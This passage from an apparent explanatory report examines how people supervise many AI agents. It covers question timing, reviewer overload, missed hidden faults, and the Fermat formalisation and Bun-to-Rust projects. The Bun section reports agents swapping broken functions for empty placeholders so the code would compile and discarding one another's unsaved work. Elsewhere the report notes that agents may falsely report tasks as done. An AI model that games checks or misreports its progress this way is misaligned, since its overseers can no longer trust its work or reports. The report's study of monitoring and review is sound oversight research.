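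An agent that asks more often may therefore be working well, and Wang and colleagues warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask. However, the advantage in this example is only 0.05 out of 3.60, and it disappears if the burden of an answer is above 1.2 instead of 1. A developer who hates interruptions could reasonably prefer the agent that searches first. The general pattern is more robust. When agents could search repeatedly, an extra unit of other work raised the best number of human answers in at least 88 per cent of the settings the researchers tested.

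### Whose question comes first

With several agents, the person also has to choose which question to answer. Answering the most urgent one first seems sensible, but Wang and colleagues show that it can be wrong. In their example, the person is always available and three agents have nothing left to do except get their information:

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance of finding the answer in one search |
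|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, at an expected total cost of 6.10 compared with 6.14 for starting with B. If C is waiting too, the person should start with B, at 7.36 compared with 7.65 for starting with A, because agent A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C. The best order for A and B depends on whether C is waiting, so no score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order.

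Working out the best order exactly soon becomes impractical because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The researchers approximate it by solving each task alone and each pair of tasks together, then adding up the delays that the tasks in each pair cause each other. For example, if two agents have no other work and cannot find their answers on their own, one has to wait for the other. The extra penalty is the smaller of the two delay penalties divided by the probability that the person is available. If the delay penalties are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the extra penalty is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2.

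Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the shortcut's cost was on average only 0.07 per cent higher than that of the best possible plan. Its cost was also 18 to 31 per cent lower on average than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task or searching once and then asking. Most of that gain came from making a sensible choice for each agent separately. Taking the other agents into account reduced the cost by only another 1.1 per cent on average, but by about 12 per cent in simulations with 48 tasks. Someone with three agents may therefore gain little from elaborate coordination of their questions.

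A test with real language models gave similar results. Four agents at a time chose suppliers for imaginary purchases, and a scripted "person" supplied missing delivery deadlines. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, allowing for the other agents saved 11 per cent on average. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. When searches were expensive but the person was always available, it saved nothing. The agents made no mistakes in reading documents or choosing suppliers, so the test did not measure how well the method works when agents make such mistakes.

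The person's job is also easier in the model than in practice. Every answer takes one period, whether the question is about a time zone or a database design, and switching between agents takes no time. Searching cannot settle every question either. When Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped, it found that 12 per cent of stops were to request passwords or other access and 11 per cent were to request approval, both of which a person normally has to give. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches, and the records might not show which one the developer would prefer.

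Even so, the assumption of one answer per period gives a simple ceiling on fan-out. A person who is available half the time can give at most one answer every two periods, which is enough for five agents that each need an answer every ten periods. If the agents found half of the answers themselves, the ceiling would rise to ten. Waymo's fleet benefits from the same effect. A coding agent can also avoid asking by guessing, which is not part of the model. Guessing would raise the ceiling just as much, but the developer might discover a wrong guess only when reading the finished code.

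## Reviewing the work that agents produce

A coding agent's change normally enters a shared program only after someone accepts it. The developer submits the change as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it, then approves it, comments or asks for corrections. Long and colleagues left this step out of the ParallelPilot experiment, but working developers usually can't skip it, and more agents produce more changes to read.

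### A company that ordered twice as many changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests and logs from two AI coding tools. The company did not limit use of the tools, so a typical firm would probably gain less.

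Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first and kept growing as developers used the tools more. In the main estimate, AI had raised output by 46 per cent by the end of the period. The increase is more certain than its size, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

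The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Reviewers also had more to read in each pull request.

### Who checked the extra changes

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to deal with. The company coped mainly by giving more of the checking to AI reviewers:

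| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because volume rose 3.1-fold, these percentages mean that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Although there was twice as much to review, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading of a correct change.

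Pull requests that the company attributed to AI took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. That time includes any wait for a reply, so it doesn't measure how long the reviewer spent on the work. These pull requests received about 9 per cent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision.

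Detailed review also got slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took more than 63 hours from first saved change to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall times recovered mainly because more pull requests bypassed this kind of review.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI software. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI, but fewer than 30 per cent of those from developers who appeared to run many agents. The rate for these developers was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic tools, so part of the gap has another cause. The figures also omit cases where a developer reads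 an agent's work alone, because that leaves no formal review.

### What reverts reveal about quality

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the beginning, even though people were checking less of the code. If agents had started breaking the product often and reviewers had missed the faults, reverts should have risen sharply. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

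It is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change rather than repair it. Reverts therefore don't reflect undiscovered security holes, code that works but will be hard to modify, or faults that developers repair with a new change. Such repairs may become more common when an agent can write them in minutes.

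Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The company's records don't show whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. He and his colleagues looked at what developers did in the week after merging a change. After AI-authored changes, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were apparently just busier. This check can't detect a repair by someone else or a fault discovered two months later.

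Growth also lowers the share slightly, because a revert comes after the change it undoes. The company's volume grew by roughly 9 per cent a month on average, so a one-month delay would make the share about a twelfth too low. That error is small compared with the error from missing faults that never lead to a revert.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

A change can pass review and still never reach a user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched people who adopted AI tools with similarly active people from a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents:

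| Output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to work that people still have to do. In their model, an agent's output is useful only if someone reviews it, so the usable amount is

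usable output = the smaller of *a* and φ × *h*,

where *a* is what the agent produces, *h* is the time people spend reviewing, and φ is how much they can review per unit of time. If a person can review four changes an hour and has five hours, the twenty-first change adds nothing.

Usable output at one stage then becomes an input to the next. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59 per cent if human effort there stayed the same. Agents that work alongside the developer exceeded that ceiling, raising the number of files changed by 187 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping with the later stages. The ceiling therefore depends on which jobs people still do.

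Review probably doesn't explain the whole gap between commits and releases. A release counts once whether it contains two new features or ten, and it comes some time after the code is written. The estimate for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases. But the figures show that counting commits, or busy agents, can greatly overstate how much more finished software people are producing.

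### Counting review as interaction time

A coding agent can report a task as complete when it isn't, so someone has to check its work, which nobody had to do when a maze robot reached its target. The work is of little use until it has been checked, so the time spent checking should count as interaction time, along with writing prompts and answering questions. Leaving it out makes an agent that rarely asks for help look much easier to supervise than it is.

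Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes on each task. The developer spends 3 minutes describing the task, 2 minutes answering a question and 25 minutes checking the result. All these figures are illustrative. As before, the average number of agents working is activity time divided by interaction time, ignoring queues:

| Case | Interaction time per task | Agents working, on average | Tasks finished per hour |
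|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out review | 5 minutes | 12 | 12 |
| Including review | 30 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Agent asks no questions | 28 minutes | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Agent works twice as fast | 30 minutes | 1 | 2 |
| Review takes half as long | 17.5 minutes | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Leaving out review makes the fan-out estimate six times too high. With review included, an agent that never asks for help barely raises fan-out, while halving the review time raises it by about 70 per cent. A faster agent halves fan-out but doesn't change how much work gets finished, because the developer can still check only two tasks an hour. When agents' output takes a long time to check, the number of tasks finished and checked per hour is a better measure than the number of agents running.

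A developer can ignore the limit for a while. With six agents running, six tasks finish every hour. The developer spends half of that hour writing prompts and answering questions, and the other half is enough to check 1.2 tasks, so 4.8 go unchecked. After eight hours, about 38 tasks are waiting for 16 hours of review.

Passing the checking to colleagues also hides the limit. The developer then spends only 5 minutes per task and can keep 12 agents busy. But 12 tasks an hour need 300 minutes of review, which is full-time work for five other people. Six people are now supervising 12 agents, or two each, the same as before. At the company with the doubling target, counting only the authors' time would have missed the doubled load on reviewers.

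### When people check closely and when they don't

These calculations assume that 25 minutes of review is enough to find the faults. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. The users checked closely when the task was important, and accepted work with little checking when they were in a hurry, didn't care much about the task, or had seen the AI do well before. Some knew they weren't checking enough, while others realised only when something went wrong. One of them discovered that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

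The researchers then ran an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent for six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden fault in the other two. Participants had to pass the tests before moving on, and the researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

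People fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which there was a result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. The extra time includes some spent on the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show how much longer they spent checking.

In 65 of the 71 failures, people did some checking beyond the required tests, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. But the checks were often the wrong kind. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the hidden fault was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 cases, people made only general checks. In another five,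 their test exposed the fault but they didn't realise what the result meant.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners in the programming language fixed about 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of faults fixed also rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second, after people had seen how their first three solutions had done. They recognised more of the faults in the second half, although they didn't check more often.

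A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a task with failed tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed task and the fault. The second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so a larger study is needed to test the effect.

Outside the laboratory, developers use similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that experienced developers tended to assume code was correct if it passed its tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved some of the agent's actions, such as running a command, without a close look.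 Reading the code later may not reveal any harm, because a command can delete data without changing the code.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem reinforces itself, because people who delegate more work lose the skills they need to check it. The link between programming skill and finding faults makes this a reasonable worry, but a short experiment can't show whether anyone's skill declined. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) tries to avoid losing skill by occasionally rewriting a risky piece of code without the agent.

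### "AI brain fry"

Even a reviewer who knows what to look for gets tired. The phrase "AI brain fry" comes from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside that surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies in January 2026. Of those who used AI, 14 per cent said they had at some time experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

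Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that people whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. According to Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds*, people with brain fry scored 33 per cent higher on decision fatigue, 11 per cent higher on minor errors and 39 per cent higher on major errors than those without it. Among those with brain fry, 34 per cent intended to quit, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

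These results are all self-reported, including the errors, since nobody counted mistakes in people's work. The main question asked people both to remember their fatigue and to name its cause. Someone with a demanding job might also have more AI to oversee and more reasons to be tired, and a single survey can't separate the effect of overseeing AI from the effect of the job's other demands.

The study also found that people felt more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with four or more. This does not mean that fan-out is three, because one tool can run ten agents, and someone can use four tools one after another without supervising any of them for long.

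In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers said that agents had lightened their workload, but many still found supervising agents mentally demanding. Agents may be taking over the easier parts of the job, which could explain both findings. If so, an hour of supervising agents may be more tiring than an hour of writing code, and people may not be able to keep up their morning review rate all day.

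### When lighter checking is reasonable

Checking everything closely would use up much of the time that agents save. Dissanayake and colleagues accept that people can sensibly put less effort into low-stakes work, and a rough calculation supports this. A review is worth doing if

chance of a fault × chance that the review finds it × cost of missing it > cost of the review.

Suppose that 5 per cent of changes contain a serious fault, a 25-minute review finds 40 per cent of these faults (about the rate in the experiment), and the only aim is to catch faults. The review is then worthwhile only if a missed fault would do harm equivalent to more than about 21 hours of work. That is unlikely for a script that someone will use once, but quite likely for code that handles payments. If 20 per cent of changes contain a serious fault, the threshold drops to about 5 hours.

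The company's experience gives this argument some support, since the share of changes with human comments fell by almost half and the share reverted didn't rise. But AI reviewers took on much more work over the same period, so we can't tell what effect lighter human checking would have had on its own. The calculation also leaves out that reviews teach colleagues how the code works.

It is hard to know how often an agent is wrong. People relax after a run of successes, but some of that work may contain faults that nobody has found. A team could get a better estimate by choosing a few accepted changes at random and examining them thoroughly. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25 per cent of developers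 already used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example gives one task in five the full 25-minute review and the rest a 5-minute look. The average review then takes 9 minutes, so interaction time falls from 30 minutes to 14 and the average number of working agents rises from 2 to 4.3. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the serious faults are in the tasks that get the full review.

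## Dozens of agents under one person: proofs and code rewrites in 2026

In each of two projects in 2026, one person directed dozens of agents for 11 days. The first project translated Bun, a widely used program, into another programming language and produced about a million lines of code. The second produced about 13 million lines for a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about one working year to read the first and 13 to read the second, so software and other agents did most of the checking.

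### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. It runs to 129 pages and, like all proofs for human readers, skips steps that an expert can fill in. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. Mathematicians expected formalising a proof of this theorem to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days in August 2026, with occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng.

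Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain how it divides up a proof:

1. An agent proves a statement by relying on several simpler ones, which may still be unproved.
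2. Lean checks that the statement really does follow from the simpler ones.
3. Each simpler statement becomes a separate task for any agent to take.
4. Once agents have proved all the pieces, the platform marks the original statement as proved.

Nobody can edit a statement after an agent submits it, so others can safely build on it. Each proof has its own file, which keeps agents from overwriting one another's work. A shared graph lists the statements that still need proofs, and agents can search plain-language descriptions to check whether a result already exists.

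Peng mostly set priorities, for example by telling the agents to finish a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Anthropic does not say how many instructions Peng gave or how long Peng spent watching the agents.

Agents wrote all the other statements, and a second agent usually checked that each one was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, they found that one statement was false as written, corrected it, and finished that branch of the proof less than three hours later. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma (a minor supporting result) because it had argued one case in words. Another agent worked the case out and found a counterexample.

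The agents often greatly overestimated how long a step would take. One step that was estimated to take weeks took 2 hours and 16 minutes. This matters because a supervisor has to decide where to spend attention and when to look again.

The finished proof contained 29,511 theorems. Because Prove2Me had checked each one separately, the team recompiled them all outside the platform and then built them as a single project. An outside tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and another, nanoda, checked the whole proof with an independently written version of Lean's core.

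One researcher steered the agents, but the project also relied on other people's work. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument published by three mathematicians. They built on Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects on the theorem.

### Moving Bun to Rust

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory explicitly. Mistakes in doing so had caused leaks and crashes, many of which Rust would prevent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port from Zig to Rust in detail. Jarred Sumner is hardly neutral, since he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

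Sumner decided at the start to port everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out when the program could safely release each piece of data and recorded this in a second document. Sumner read over both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

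About 50 automated workflows did the rest. In a typical one, an agent wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked in four copies of the project, 16 to a copy. Once they had translated every file, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the workflow divided these among the agents as tasks. Later tasks came from failing tests.

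Two minutes into the full translation, agents began disrupting one another's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Sumner had Claude ban those commands in the workflow's instructions. Later, when the goal was to make the code compile, agents replaced broken functions with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

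In both cases, Sumner changed the instructions for all the agents instead of repairing individual files. He spent most of the 11 days monitoring and adjusting the workflows and reading their output. That sounds like much closer supervision than Peng's occasional instructions, although neither account gives the number of hours spent supervising.

Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year by hand. He also had a large advantage in Bun's existing test suite, whose roughly 60,000 tests made more than a million individual checks. Because the tests were in TypeScript, they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions.

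### How automatic checks save attention

Reading an agent's work can take most of the time a developer spends on it. An automatic check sends most failures back to the agent, which tries again without involving anyone. The check also limits how far an agent can go wrong unnoticed, because Lean rejects a proof with a missing step even if the agent is confident in it.

Someone still has to prepare the check and deal with tasks that the agents cannot finish. The person's time per task is roughly

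(time to prepare the check ÷ tasks it covers) + (share of tasks needing the person × time for each).

Suppose an agent works for 60 minutes on each task, the check takes 10 hours to prepare, and a task that needs the person takes 15 minutes of his or her time. Dividing 60 minutes by the person's time per task gives the average number of agents working, ignoring queues. The figures are invented:

| Tasks covered by the check | Share needing the person | Person's time per task | Agents working |
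|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 0.9 minutes | 67 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 3.6 minutes | 17 |
| 20 | 2% | 30.3 minutes | 2 |

With only 20 tasks, preparing the check takes as long per task as briefing the agents and reading all their work did in the earlier coding example, and one person can again keep two agents busy. With 1,000 tasks, preparation takes only 0.6 minutes per task. If 20 per cent of the tasks need the person, exceptions add an average of 3 minutes per task and largely determine how many agents one person can supervise, as they did for commands to large groups of robots. If only 2 per cent do, exceptions add 0.3 minutes, which is less than preparation takes.

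The Fermat and Bun projects suited this approach because thousands of tasks shared one check that already existed. Carlini's project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, where 16 agents worked without active human intervention, suited it too. A C compiler turns programs written in C into a form that a computer can run, and this one had to be able to compile the core of Linux. Most office work has no test nearly as clear.

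### The right theorem and the right tests

Lean can check that a proof supports the statement as written, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues warn that a statement written by an AI may leave out a condition or be true for a trivial reason. They cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements matched their intended meaning.

In a standard Prove2Me project, a person must therefore approve the final goal, its definitions and the main milestones one at a time. An agent that has not seen the original text translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, so the person can compare the translation with the original without reading Lean. Agents can add any number of intermediate statements without approval. If one of them is false, nobody can prove it, so it wastes effort but does not make the final theorem wrong.

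Fermat's Last Theorem was unusually easy to check in this way because its statement takes one line and involves only whole numbers. A more specialised theorem might depend on dozens of definitions, any of which could be subtly wrong. Even in the Fermat proof, the agents proved several famous theorems only in the special cases they needed. This doesn't affect the final result, but it would be a mistake to reuse one of those theorems as the general version.

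The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made a bogus short proof of the theorem appear valid in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Such bugs are a good reason to use a second, independently written checker, as Anthropic did with nanoda.

A test suite gives a weaker guarantee because it covers only the cases that someone thought to include. Bun's tests all passed on six platforms before Sumner accepted the new code, and he made sure that they were not being skipped. The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some projects needed.

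The new version has these faults, but it also fixes 128 old bugs. It has also had heavy use, because Claude Code has run on it since June. Willison (2026) found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code uses it.

Automatic checks also cover only the qualities they were built to test. About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof. By Claude's count, roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file word for word. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 19 per cent of the proof files needed individual repairs. Lean accepts a valid proof however repetitive it is, so if people have to maintain the result, someone must set requirements beyond validity.

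### Why 64 agents was not a measured limit

Neither project measured the workload of the person in charge or tried different numbers of agents to find a maximum. Sumner used four copies of the project partly because a separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk. The figure of 64 agents therefore reflects his computer's capacity as well as his attention, and he might have managed more or done just as well with fewer.

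The number of agents needed also depends heavily on how they work. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me wrote 151,000 lines of Lean for one textbook in 13 days. Another group's system had used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines for a different textbook in a week. A bigger team doesn't necessarily write more, though the books and models differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that Prove2Me is better.

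*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents and no researcher steering them. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database instead of Prove2Me. They finished in 28.7 hours, and their proof was one-seventh as long as the first. But they had an easier start because the researchers gave them 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, and 47 proved lemmas from the first run.

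Nobody directed the 1,000 agents during the run, so it does not show that one person can supervise that many. Software checked every command before an agent could carry it out, and a second system reviewed the team's actions. Before each agent had its own virtual machine, the computer was again the limit. More than half of the runs with 100 agents on a single machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran short of memory, disk space or processing power.

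The 1,000 agents may not all have been busy. Together they produced about 2 billion tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes), compared with 6 billion in the first run. If "dozens" of agents in the first run meant 50, the average agent in the second run wrote about a sixth as much per hour. Many may have spent long periods waiting, though a newer model may also need fewer words.

### Supervising agents through other agents

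With a lead agent, a person can read one agent's reports instead of following hundreds of agents. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) analyses such arrangements using the economic theory of incentives. In its model, a designer sets up a team of independent AI agents that respond to rewards and penalties. The designer has to choose the number of agents and their rewards together because both affect the team's results.

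Ray proves that the best team size depends on the circumstances but the best rewards do not, so a designer with a different project should change only the size of the team. The result still holds if the designer employs a supervising agent to manage the others. When supervisors and workers vary in quality, Ray finds that matching the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient.

A small example, which is not part of Ray's model, suggests when this matching makes sense. One worker gets 80 per cent of tasks right and another 50 per cent. One supervisor catches 90 per cent of errors and another 60 per cent. Each worker does 100 tasks. The middle column is the sum of worker quality × supervisor quality for the two pairs, on the assumption that good supervision multiplies what a good worker can achieve. The last column is the number of errors that get past the supervisors.

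| Best supervisor works with | Combined value | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Best worker | 1.02 | 22 |
| Weaker worker | 0.93 | 13 |

If the supervisor's job is to help workers achieve more, the best supervisor should be paired with the best worker, as Ray concludes. But a supervisor who is there to catch errors is most useful checking the weaker worker, who makes more of them, so the best supervisor should go there. Someone who wants to leave a team of agents unattended may care more about missed errors than total output.

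Cost can also favour an uneven pairing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that a strong model directing cheaper ones reached 96 per cent of the strong model's performance on a web-research test, at 46 per cent of the cost. This doesn't contradict Ray, because Anthropic was choosing which models to pay for, whereas matching is about how to pair supervisors and workers whose quality is already fixed.

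Ray's assumption about rewards fits the two projects only loosely. Prove2Me gives contributors credit when other proofs reuse their statements, but Sumner improved his agents' work by changing their instructions. Ray's results are also theoretical, so they don't measure how much human attention a supervising agent saves in practice.

### When another layer hides errors

A reviewing agent is most useful if it does not rely on the worker's explanation of its work. Sumner gave his reviewers the changed code without the author's reasoning and told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. In the Fermat project, the second reviewer exposed the false lemma by doing a calculation that the first had skipped.

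A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses 20 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 20 per cent still do. Sumner used only Claude to write and review the code. Most of the faults that reached users came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, which a reviewer comparing the two versions could easily overlook.

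The empty placeholders were more worrying because each one removed a compiler error, so a supervisor who watched only the error count would have overestimated the progress. The reviewing agents apparently let some of them through until Sumner added his rule. A person who supervises through other agents still needs to read some of the underlying work, preferably samples they choose themselves.

Managing a team is also harder when there is no clear measure of success. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki et al., 2025) tested GPT-5-based managers on 20 workflows and found that they struggled to reach the goals, respect the constraints and finish quickly all at once. The lead agent in the 1,000-agent run was a much newer model, but it could also use Lean to check which statements were finished. In separate tests, Anthropic found that coordination was much harder when agents depended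 on one another's work, as they do in larger software projects.

What the agents tell their supervisors also matters. When the last piece of the Fermat proof was complete, someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalised. A Claude agent decided that its reply had to explain what Prove2Me's "proved" mark meant and say that an independent recheck was still to come. A simple "yes" would have been quicker to read, but the person would not have known about the recheck.
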